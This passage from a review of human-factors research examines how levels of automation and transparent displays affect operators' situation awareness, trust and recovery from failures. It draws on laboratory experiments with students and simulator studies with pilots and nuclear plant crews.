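Students recovered worst from a failure at levels 3 and 8, taking longer to regain control and dealing with fewer boxes once they had it. Both levels involved queuing up boxes in advance, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that students were thinking about future tasks and overlooked what was happening at the time. The US Air Force's advice against long queues of tasks is based partly on this evidence.

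Of the awareness measures, only comprehension differed between levels of automation. It was better at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the student did not have to select options alone, than under manual control or at the other levels. Even full automation improved comprehension, the opposite of what Endsley and Kiris had found. Kaber and Endsley argued that selecting, monitoring and planning left the students too little time to take in the situation. In a task this busy, automation can increase awareness by freeing attention.

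The level 8 results are especially hard to explain with any simple account of how awareness helps recovery, because students at that level had relatively good comprehension but were among the slowest to recover. Part of the reason may be that the experimenters asked their questions in trials without failures. A student may know which boxes matter most while the automation is working but not know what to do first when it stops.

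Later experiments had mixed results. Awareness fell as automation increased in a 2000 study by Kaber, Onal and Endsley, but rose slightly in a 2004 study by Kaber and Endsley. In the 2004 study, the level of automation mainly affected awareness, while the time spent under automatic control mainly affected workload. The National Academies concluded that intermediate levels of automation give operators better awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

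The level of automation can also change during a task. In adaptive automation, the system switches between automatic and manual control, for instance at set times or when the operator's performance drops. Experimenters have found that periods of manual work can keep people more engaged and help them retain their skills. Operators who do the switching themselves can prepare for the change, and this arrangement has generally worked better in the few studies that compare the two. But operators may be too busy to change the level when they most need to.

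### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens compared automation to a tree felled by a lumberjack: the taller the tree, the harder it falls. By this analogy, more automation improves performance when everything works but worsens it when the automation fails. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested the idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

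They defined the degree of automation by the stage of the task the machine reaches and by how much it does at each stage. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver it through an infusion pump. The degree of automation is higher when the machine does more of these things or does them with less human involvement.

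Many of the original papers did not report effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions in each experiment and treated them as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is +1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher score, −1 if every step goes with a lower one, and zero if there is no consistent direction. The averages were as follows.

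| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit while the automation worked is the best supported of these results. Only one of the 16 experiments showed the opposite, and three showed no effect. The result for workload is weaker, since ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. They rose in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 study. Yet in a 1997 paper on what appears to be the same experiment, Kaber and Endsley wrote that automation had improved comprehension by giving the students less to do, which is hard to reconcile with the higher workload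 ratings.

Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, both in studies by Endsley and Kaber. Onnasch and colleagues tested only for effects in the direction they had predicted, and obtained *p*-values of 0.049 for awareness and 0.031 for performance after a breakdown. Allowing for an effect in either direction would double these to about 0.10 and 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their measure of awareness included both answers to direct questions and errors such as following wrong advice, so some of the apparent loss of awareness may be poor performance instead.

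The trade-off looked much stronger when Onnasch and colleagues selected six experiments in which the machine went from helping people interpret information to recommending or choosing actions. The degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with performance while the automation worked and −0.90 with performance after it broke down. They inferred that people who still choose their own actions are better prepared to take over. This fits the idea of passive processing, but the −0.90 figure is much less secure than it looks, because only two of the six experiments have a result for performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey were involved in both.

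Onnasch and colleagues found that, on average, each increase in automation brought some benefit while the system worked and some risk when it failed. They found no safe middle level, so they doubted the general advice that medium levels are best. They recommended keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if taking over is a serious concern. They also checked whether clearer displays reduced the trade-off and found no sign that they did, but had too few studies to rule it out.

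The meta-analysis tested the part of the conundrum about how much a machine does. For reliability, Onnasch and colleagues cite earlier research on warning systems that found a similar pattern, in which people coped worse with the failures of more reliable systems. This evidence is narrower because an operator with a warning system still does the main task.

Some researchers reject levels of automation altogether. According to the National Academies, these critics argue that the levels assume a fixed division of work and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley reply that the levels can change during a task, and that designers still have to decide who does what. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more serious objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, where they doubt that the existing data are suitable for designing complex workplaces.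 Results from studies of nuclear plant crews also conflict with the trade-off.

### Brain measures of awareness

Because SAGAT is not useful during real work, Festa, Kim and colleagues, including Endsley, tested whether brain measurements could track awareness instead (*Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, 2025). Participants worked on several simulated tasks at once at three levels of difficulty, and in another condition they only monitored the automation. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) in 29 people and used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the brain (fNIRS) in 24. These groups overlapped, with 18 people having both measurements.

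Participants scored only about half as well on SAGAT when monitoring the tasks as when performing them. SAGAT tests awareness directly, so this result doesn't rely on inferring awareness from errors, which might have other causes. But the comparison is only between doing the work and watching it, so it provides little evidence about intermediate levels of automation.

An EEG index of engagement predicted awareness even after the researchers controlled for workload, difficulty and task performance. The fNIRS measurements did not correlate with awareness. EEG also distinguished active work from monitoring with 76% accuracy, but a device that warned pilots with that accuracy would give many false alarms. It would also need to distinguish a pilot who is monitoring attentively from one who has lost track, which is harder than recognising that a pilot is monitoring.

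### Staged failures and real ones

Kaber and Endsley's students experienced six failures in 20 minutes. After one failure, people expect another and probably watch more closely, so experiments with frequent failures are likely to overestimate how many rare failures operators would catch. An experimenter can avoid this by counting only the first failure, but then gets just one observation from each participant.

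The failures were also unusually obvious. The meta-analysis counted only complete breakdowns as failures, in which people had to resume the task by hand. When a GPS receiver goes on supplying plausible but wrong positions, the crew must first discover the error, and recovery times after a breakdown do not show how long that would take.

Other differences may make laboratory results too pessimistic. Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, who lacked a professional crew's training, procedures, colleagues and reasons to care about the outcome. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but only three of the experiments used experts. A session of about an hour also cannot reproduce the gradual loss of manual skill. The experiments are more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how often a working crew will catch a failure.

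### When more reliable automation is still safer

That estimate matters because the conundrum does not imply that better automation causes more accidents. If a system fails with probability *f* each time someone uses it, and the operator catches a share *c* of the failures in time, the probability of an uncaught failure is

*f* × (1 − *c*).

In the invented figures below, the older system fails once in 100 uses and its operators catch 90% of the failures.

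| System | Failures per 1,000 uses | Share caught | Uncaught failures per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 10 | 90% | 1.0 |
| New system, ten times as reliable | 1 | 20% | 0.8 |
| New system, five times as reliable | 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| Older system with exceptionally good operators | 10 | 99% | 0.1 |

The system that is ten times as reliable has slightly fewer uncaught failures, even though its operators miss 80% of failures instead of 10%. Failures are ten times rarer, while the share missed is only eight times as high. With these starting figures, a tenfold improvement in reliability can never increase the number of uncaught failures, because even if operators missed every failure, one per 1,000 uses would go uncaught, the same as before.

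If the new system is only five times as reliable as the old one, its operators must catch at least half of its failures to keep the number of uncaught failures from rising. The result also depends heavily on how well operators caught the old system's failures. If they caught 99% of them, eight times as many failures go uncaught with the new system, even though it fails a tenth as often.

A count of uncaught failures doesn't measure how much harm each one does. An operator who is far out of the loop may notice a failure so late that the consequences are worse, and the failures that remain in a very reliable system may be the hardest to deal with. In the example, the new system loses its advantage if each uncaught failure does 25% more harm than before. It also loses its advantage in total accidents if people use it 25% more because they trust it, unless the extra use replaces something more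 dangerous. However, the calculation leaves out the better routine performance that more automation usually brings.

To catch a failure, an operator must notice it and take over in time. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking control of an automated vehicle. Suppose the new system's operators notice half of its failures and deal with 40% of those in time, which gives the 20% in the table. If a better display helped them notice 75%, they would catch 30%, and uncaught failures would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 per 1,000 uses. Teaching them to take over faster would also help, but only with the failures they notice.

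Endsley concluded that the conundrum will undermine performance and safety in many applications for as long as automation needs human oversight. In the example, the new system is safer than the old one but less safe than it would be with attentive operators. If operators still caught 90% of the new system's failures, only 0.1 failures per 1,000 uses would get through, so their lost awareness adds 0.7 per 1,000.

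## Laboratory experiments on showing operators what the system is doing

Endsley's main remedy for lost awareness is a transparent interface. Researchers have tested such interfaces mostly on students in simplified military simulations. In a typical experiment, a computer repeatedly recommends one of two plans, and the participant either accepts the recommendation or picks the other plan. Some displays show more of the computer's reasoning than others. The experimenter knows which plan is better and can calculate how often participants accept right advice (the hit rate) and reject wrong advice (the correct rejection rate). If both rates rise, people have become more selective about relying on the system, which researchers usually take as a sign of better-calibrated trust.

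These experiments test only part of Endsley's theory, because participants have to decide about every recommendation and so cannot fall out of the loop as the officers of the Royal Majesty did.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, had participants direct a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes, made the agent's first choice wrong.

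The levels loosely followed Chen's transparency model. At the lowest level, participants saw only the plan. The middle level added the agent's reasoning, such as how the vehicles' speed and capabilities had affected its choice. The highest level also showed uncertainty, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, gives the results. The first row of the table is calculated from the increases it reports.

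| Information on the display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Adding the reasoning raised correct use of the agent by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct use by a further 2 points, which was not statistically significant, and correct rejection by a further 14. Since five in eight recommendations were right, the share of correct decisions rose from about 68% to 80% and then to 86%. A participant who accepted every recommendation would have scored 62.5%.

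Participants trusted the agent's suggestions more at the highest level of transparency than at the lowest, even though they rejected more of its mistakes. Transparency also made their reliance more selective and improved their decisions, and Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

Some features of the experiment favoured this result. The agent was wrong more than a third of the time, so checking its advice was worthwhile. The information it displayed was always accurate, even when its recommendation was wrong. Before each mission, participants also received messages containing the kind of outside information that the agent failed to take into account. A hint of doubt may have been enough to make them recheck those messages, but it would have been less useful if they had not had that information.

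Other experiments on uncertainty had mixed results. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a similar interface and found that performance rose when the display included uncertainty, but participants seemed to find it less usable. Bhaskara notes that this evaluation did not report its statistics in full. Another 2016 experiment, by Selkowitz and colleagues, tested displays for a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. Participants who saw the robot's predicted outcomes had better comprehension and projection than those who saw only its reasoning, and their trust was higher than with the simpler displays. Participants who also saw how uncertain the predictions were had neither advantage.

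### When extra detail does harm

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) found a clearer adverse result in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*. Participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while an agent suggested route changes. One group saw only the suggestion, a second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog, and a third saw the reason and how old that information was.

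People who saw the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw only the suggestion, and they were no more likely to reject right ones. Adding the age of the report removed most of this benefit. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog may no longer be true, and participants who are unsure how to interpret it may go along with the agent.

In this experiment, a designer who chose between the displays by their trust scores would have picked the wrong one. According to Bhaskara, trust was lowest in the group that saw only the reason, which also accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, and highest in the group that also saw the report's age. The differences in trust were small, and the overall comparison between groups was not significant.

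In the first convoy experiment, participants had information only about their current route. In a second, they also had information about the alternative the agent suggested, and giving the agent's reasons then had little effect on how readily they accepted wrong suggestions. Reasons may matter less to people who can judge a suggestion for themselves.

Few of these experiments tested whether transparency improves situation awareness and mental models, as Endsley's theory requires. Of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, only the one by Selkowitz and colleagues measured awareness, and none tested participants' mental models. Boyce, Chen and colleagues also measured awareness in an earlier test of the robot's display, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015). They divided 45 students into three groups, who saw the robot's status, its status and reasoning, or its status,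 reasoning and projections. Awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. Trust rose over the session only among those who saw the status and reasoning. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on awareness, but it does show that trust can rise without a measurable gain in awareness.

### The 2024 experiment on reasons and confidence

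*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a larger test of transparency. The 131 student participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles in each mission. The better choice depended on how long each vehicle would take, how much fuel it would use and how easily others could detect it. The importance of these three factors varied between missions, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could change a vehicle's scores on them. A program called the Recommender recommended one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle.

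The Recommender was right in 75% of missions. When it was wrong, it had left out a relevant condition or miscalculated the effect of one. Each student did 100 missions with a less transparent display, which showed only how much weight the Recommender gave each factor. In another 100 missions, a more transparent display also showed which vehicle it rated better on each factor, and bar charts of how it had calculated the scores. If the Recommender had left out rain, the chart had no rain symbol, so students could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. In some missions, the chart contained an error too small to make the advice wrong, so students could not simply reject the advice whenever they spotted a mistake.

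For 67 of the students, the Recommender also stated its confidence in each recommendation. The other 64 did not see this. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report these averages:

| Measure | No confidence shown: less → more transparent | Confidence shown: less → more transparent | Effect size of transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% → 91% | 87% → 91% | 0.34 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% → 73% | 72% → 73% | No significant effect |
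| Telling right advice from wrong (*d′*) | 1.79 → 2.18 | 1.83 → 2.13 | 0.16 |
| Bias (*c*; negative means towards agreeing) | −0.23 → −0.40 | −0.27 → −0.39 | 0.18 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s → 10.7 s | 11.4 s → 10.7 s | 0.09 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 → 4.3 | 4.5 → 4.2 | 0.07 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.29 → 2.58 | 2.52 → 2.62 | 0.05 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57 → 61 | 58 → 61 | 0.05 |

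The effect size is partial eta squared, roughly the share of the variation that transparency explains after removing the effects of other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. Transparency therefore had a large effect on how much of the correct advice people accepted, but a fairly small effect on trust. Average trust stayed below the midpoint of the scale even with the more transparent display. Among students who saw the Recommender's confidence, the rise in trust was not significant.

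The more transparent display raised the share of correct decisions from about 82% or 83% to about 86%. In 20 practice missions without advice, the two groups of students had chosen correctly 84% and 82% of the time. With the less transparent display, they did about as well as they had alone, although they had more experience by then. They still beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the advice, but they did noticeably better than in practice only with the more transparent display.

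### Why people can become more discerning and more biased

According to the table, transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong and also more biased towards agreeing with it. This sounds contradictory, but both results come from the same change in behaviour. The measures *d′* and *c* belong to signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. If *H* is the share of right advice that people accept, *F* is the share of wrong advice that they accept, and *z* converts a proportion to its position on a normal curve, then

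*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

In the 2024 experiment, participants accepted more right advice (*H* rose) and about as much wrong advice as before (*F* hardly changed). A rise in *H* alone increases *d′* and makes *c* more negative, so a more negative *c* does not necessarily mean that people are accepting more wrong advice.

Some bias towards agreeing is also sensible when three-quarters of the advice is right. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, people make the most correct decisions when

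*c* = ln(1/3) / *d′*.

For the students who did not see the Recommender's confidence, this comes to about −0.6 with the less transparent display and −0.5 with the more transparent one. Their actual values were −0.23 and −0.40, so by this standard they agreed too little, and transparency brought them closer to the ideal. But if accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the ideal value is zero, and the shift towards agreement took them further from it.

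### Better decisions with the same errors

It matters whether transparency helps operators accept right recommendations or reject wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 recommendations are right, and a more transparent display raises acceptance of the right ones from 80% to 92% but leaves rejection of the wrong ones at 60%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 69 |
| Right advice rejected | 15 | 6 |
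| Wrong advice rejected | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 84 |

Correct decisions rise from 75 to 84, but the same 10 errors get through. If accepting wrong advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting right advice, total harm falls only from 115 units to 106, about 8%, even though wrong decisions fall by more than a third. Overall accuracy can even improve while safety gets worse. If operators had rejected only 40% of the wrong advice, 15 errors would have got through instead of 10, but correct decisions would still have risen from 75 to 79.

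Several experiments have had results like those in the table. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe two earlier ones, by Tatasciore and colleagues in 2023 and by Tatasciore and Loft in 2024. In both, transparency helped mainly because people accepted correct advice more often, and it again increased their bias towards agreement. The result was worse in an experiment published by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, where greater transparency led people to reject incorrect advice less often and made them poorer at telling correct advice from incorrect.

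One explanation is that people treat a detailed display as a sign that the advice is sound, and don't check the details. Researchers call the general tendency to use a machine's advice as a shortcut, instead of looking for information oneself, automation bias. In the 2024 experiment, participants took about 11 seconds over correct decisions, less than half the time allowed, and decided faster when there was more to read. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that they lacked time to compare the charts with the map.

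The benefit of transparency also seems to depend on how often the machine fails. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarise a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants knew in advance how reliable the adviser was. Transparency helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low but not when it was high. Similarly, transparency greatly improved rejection of wrong advice in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, where the agent was wrong in three missions out of eight.

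If this pattern holds more widely, transparency helps least with the problem that Endsley's automation conundrum describes. Operators of a very reliable system already accept nearly all of its correct advice, so transparency can improve their decisions mainly by helping them catch its rare errors, which they have little reason to look for. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in their tasks and displays.

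### Why stated confidence did not help

The Recommender's confidence was well calibrated. It was "highly" confident in half the missions and right in 90% of them, and "somewhat" confident in the other half and right in 60%. Participants learned these accuracy rates in training. Even so, the students who saw this information did no better overall than those who did not, and the two groups did not differ in speed, workload, trust or usability ratings.

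Participants did use the information about the Recommender's confidence. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of its right advice and rejected 74% of its wrong advice. When it was highly confident, they accepted 91% of the right advice but rejected only 64% of the wrong. They relied on it more when it was more confident, but didn't get significantly better at telling right advice from wrong. Since each level of confidence came up equally often, the effects roughly cancelled out.

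The task also left little room for improvement. When the Recommender was highly confident, participants made the correct decision about 88% of the time, and would have done so 90% of the time by accepting all its advice. When it was somewhat confident, its advice was still more likely to be right than wrong, so participants had to check it to know whether to reject it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had expected low confidence to prompt people to study the Recommender's reasoning more closely, making the more transparent display especially useful in those missions, but they found no sign of this.

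Showing a system's confidence is more useful when that information alone can change the operator's decision. In a 2006 experiment with pilots, McGuirl and Sarter tested an aid that was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% of the time when its confidence was low. A pilot who did the opposite of every low-confidence recommendation would have been right 75% of the time. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence followed less wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability, but some rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

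Research on other aids is similarly mixed. Bartlett and McCarley's participants judged whether images contained more blue or orange dots, and did no better when the aid included a confidence rating. In studies by Wiczorek and colleagues, people responded better to alarms that graded how likely a critical event was than to simple on-off alarms. These participants were doing a second task at the same time, and Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft suggest that a confidence rating is more useful to people who have little time to check for themselves.

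They also distinguish confidence in the advice as a whole from uncertainty about a particular part of the situation, such as the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed. In Endsley and Jones's terms, an operator who sees a note about fog knows which kind of uncertainty is involved and what to look into. This may be why showing uncertainty helped Mercado and colleagues' participants reject wrong advice, while a general confidence rating had no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment. However, no experiment described here compared the two on the same task.

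Confidence ratings are most dangerous when the system lacks information and doesn't detect the gap, because people are then less likely to question the advice just when they need to. The autopilot of the Royal Majesty, for example, would presumably have reported high confidence until the ship ran aground.

### Whether people look at the extra information

A transparent display can only help people who study it, so *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would use extra information more carefully if they could ask for it. In two experiments, 73 and 88 students completed missions with an automated adviser that was right 80% of the time. They used each fixed display in some missions and chose how much information to see in others.

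Participants chose the more transparent display in only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although choosing it had almost no downside. In the second experiment, 21 of the 88 participants never chose it. In the first, students asked for it more often when they expected a mission to be difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not make participants better at telling right advice from wrong.

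The fixed displays did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell right advice from wrong in either experiment. In the first, the more transparent display raised acceptance of right advice from 88% to 92%, but again increased the bias towards agreement. Mixing the two displays from one mission to the next may have made it harder for students to learn to use the additional information. In the second experiment, each display had its own block of 50 missions. The more transparent display made no difference in the first block, but by the last block, people using it were better at telling right advice from wrong than people using the less transparent one. If people need practice to use the additional information, short experiments will underestimate the benefits of transparency.

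Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these experiments with four of their group's earlier ones. Across all six, transparency improved discrimination, speed, workload, trust and usability. With more transparency, participants accepted correct advice more often but did not reliably reject wrong advice more often. The pattern in the 2024 experiment is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although all six experiments used much the same task, with participants who were new to it. Some of the group's experiments also added time pressure or a second task. These made people use the advice less well, and transparency did not reduce that effect.

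Another possibility is that recommendations themselves discourage people from examining the information. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by showing 142 students different amounts of information, with and without a recommendation. With a recommendation, students made faster and more accurate decisions but were worse at judging whether the information on the display was correct, which suggests that they examined it less closely.

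Extra information raised operators' trust with or without a recommendation, but it significantly improved their accuracy only when they had one. Without one, it sped up their decisions. Leaving out the recommendation may therefore lead operators to check the data more carefully but still choose less well.

Some of these differences may come from the operators rather than the display. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that people's ability to use the information may depend on how well they control their attention. Some operators may therefore gain little even when the average improves.

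### Why the reviews disagree

Reviews of this research range from enthusiastic to doubtful. In 2022, van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a general trend towards better awareness and performance without extra workload. They applied this conclusion to people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, but not to those who only monitor it. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed, and increased both situation awareness and dependence on the automation.

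By contrast, Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, because an average from only ten studies with varying results can be too uncertain to distinguish a useful benefit from none.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which outcome a reviewer uses, and the 2024 experiment could count as strong, modest or no support for transparency. The standardised gain from transparency (Cohen's *d*) was between 0.57 and 0.70 for accepting correct advice and between 0.32 and 0.39 for telling correct advice from incorrect, with no reliable gain in rejecting incorrect advice.

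Reviewers also count different things as transparency. Sargent and colleagues included displays of the raw data behind the advice, ratings of the machine's confidence, and instruction in how its algorithms work. These may have different effects, as the 2024 experiment found for reasoning and confidence, so a review's average effect depends partly on how many studies of each kind it includes.

The increase in dependence that Sargent and colleagues found could explain part of the gain in accuracy. Suppose again that 75 of 100 recommendations are right, and that a new display leads people to accept 90% of both right and wrong advice, up from 80%. Correct decisions rise from 65 to 70, even though people are no more selective and follow an average of 22.5 wrong recommendations instead of 20. To find out whether transparency improves the calibration of trust, a review has to pool results on accepting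 right advice separately from results on rejecting wrong advice, as Tatasciore and colleagues did for their six experiments.

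## Studies with professional pilots and nuclear plant crews

A transparent display could be more or less useful to pilots and plant operators than to students. Professionals have detailed mental models, so they may see from a falling water level that the automation has gone wrong, without a display of its reasoning. They may also get more out of such a display than a student who is still learning what the symbols mean. But they have practised ways of scanning their instruments, which a new panel can disrupt.

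Professionals also work in crews and follow written procedures. One crew member can catch what another has missed, although nobody did on the Royal Majesty. Crew members have different jobs and may need different information. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) presents a nuclear experiment in which the effect of a handheld display on people's understanding of the plant depended on their role. Operators follow procedures for what to check and when, whether or not they trust the automation, so their behaviour may reveal less about their trust than a student's does.

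The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notes that systematic experiments with real operators and full scenarios are difficult to run. Simulators are common, however. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to have simulators for testing operators, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*. Much of the research with professional crews comes from the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme in Norway with its own simulator laboratory.

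### Displays for automated components

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation in individual parts of the plant was doing. This automation is of five kinds:

- Interlocks block actions that would be unsafe in the current situation.
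- Controllers regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
- Limitations keep the plant within its normal operating values.
- Protections keep it within safety-critical values.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

Operators can easily overlook this kind of automation. If a pump does not start when an operator presses the button, the pump may be broken, or an interlock may be blocking it because a valve is closed. When the display shows the interlock, the operator can tell which it is and whether to call maintenance or open the valve.

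Transparency appeared to improve the crews' performance in both of the experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson analysed. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) had earlier described two Halden experiments on how licensed operators handled automation malfunctions. One interface gave explicit feedback on the automation in graphics and words, while the other left operators to infer what the automation was doing. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well operators and automation performed together, but it identified specific changes that the interface needed. The second found a clear effect. These may be the same two experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson analysed, so they are not necessarily independent evidence. The results suggest that a design principle can appear useless until designers find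 a good way to apply it.

### Displays for an agent that carries out procedures

In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, an automated agent took control of the plant and carried out operating procedures. Dedicated displays showed the crews what the agent was doing, but the benefits seen with components did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution in extending the transparency principle from components to agents.

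Slides from a talk by Jamieson, collected in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011), describe an agent of this kind, probably the same one. It started up a reactor from cold and brought it to 50% power. The displays showed the agent's status, its planned activities and the steps of its current action. If a problem arose, the agent paused and kept the plant as it was until an operator dealt with it and pressed "Continue".

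Operators generally liked the design. They thought it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen, and the displays increased their trust. Yet crews performed their tasks no better with the agent than without it and were worse at detecting problems, so this is another case in which trust rose without better oversight. The comparison cannot show whether the displays caused the worse detection, because crews supervising the same agent with poorer displays might have detected even fewer problems.

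Familiarity may explain some of the difference between components and agents. Operators had worked with interlocks and controllers for years, so the new displays filled gaps in mental models they already had. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, the operators were not used to automation that took active control of the whole plant. They may have needed more practice before they could tell a sensible plan from a bad one.

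Operators may also need control over an agent, in addition to transparency. Jamieson's slides contrast two approaches to design. One treats automation as a machine with hidden workings that the designer must make visible. The other treats it as a member of the team, which people must also be able to direct. The operators who tried the start-up agent asked for more control over it and were unsure what to do when it paused. Being able to predict an agent's next action is of limited use if the operator can only let it continue or leave it on hold.

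### Who controls the handoff

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, varied information and control in the same experiment. Twenty-four US Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a computer: turning off warning lights, retuning radios on spoken instructions, keeping a drifting circle on a target and managing the fuel in two tanks. An automated system could take over any of the tasks. It scored 85% on tracking and about 80% on the others, slightly better than a novice.

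The system estimated the pilot's workload from a model of how much the current tasks interfered with one another. It called for the automation to take a task when the estimate rose above an upper threshold, and for the pilot to take one back when it fell below a lower threshold. With voluntary handoffs, a switch changed colour to suggest the handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the system made the change and the pilot could not reverse it.

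The transparent display added a panel with a graph of estimated workload, the thresholds, and settings for changing how the system made its decisions. The opaque display showed pilots only the switches. Each pilot did a ten-minute session in each of the four conditions, and the experimenters froze the task from time to time to ask SAGAT questions.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that the transparent display raised workload (*p* = .002) and that the opaque display gave better comprehension and projection. They also concluded that trust depended on the handoff method (*p* = .002) but not significantly on transparency (*p* = .098). They recommend opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as the default. Some of their averages contradict these conclusions. In the table, higher task and multitasking efficiency scores mean better performance.

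| Average | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 64 | 67 | 68 | 67 |
| Radio score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Workload, as rated by pilots (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
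| Rated understanding of the automation (1 to 7) | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Rated performance of the automation (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Looking time spent on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Comprehension was better with the opaque display, but projection was more than twice as high with the transparent one. Both differences were statistically significant.

The conclusion about workload is also doubtful. It rests on a significant result from a test of ten measures combined, which does not by itself show which display was more demanding. When the measures were tested separately, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed significantly between displays. Both were better with the transparent display, and the pilots' own ratings of workload hardly differed. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of their performance scores so that higher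 numbers would always mean more workload, which may have caused the confusion. If the averages are right, the experiment does not justify making opaque displays the default.

However, it provides only limited support for transparency. One of the projection questions was how many seconds remained until the next prompt to rate workload, which has little to do with understanding the automation. The transparent condition also let pilots adjust the system, so it gave them some control as well as information.

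Control over handoffs had clearer benefits. When pilots decided on the handoffs, their comprehension averaged 0.84, compared with 0.64 when the system decided. They also did much better on the radio task, but their perception of basic facts was somewhat worse. Part of the gain in comprehension may come from memory, because one question asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and pilots would recall this more easily if they had done the switching themselves.

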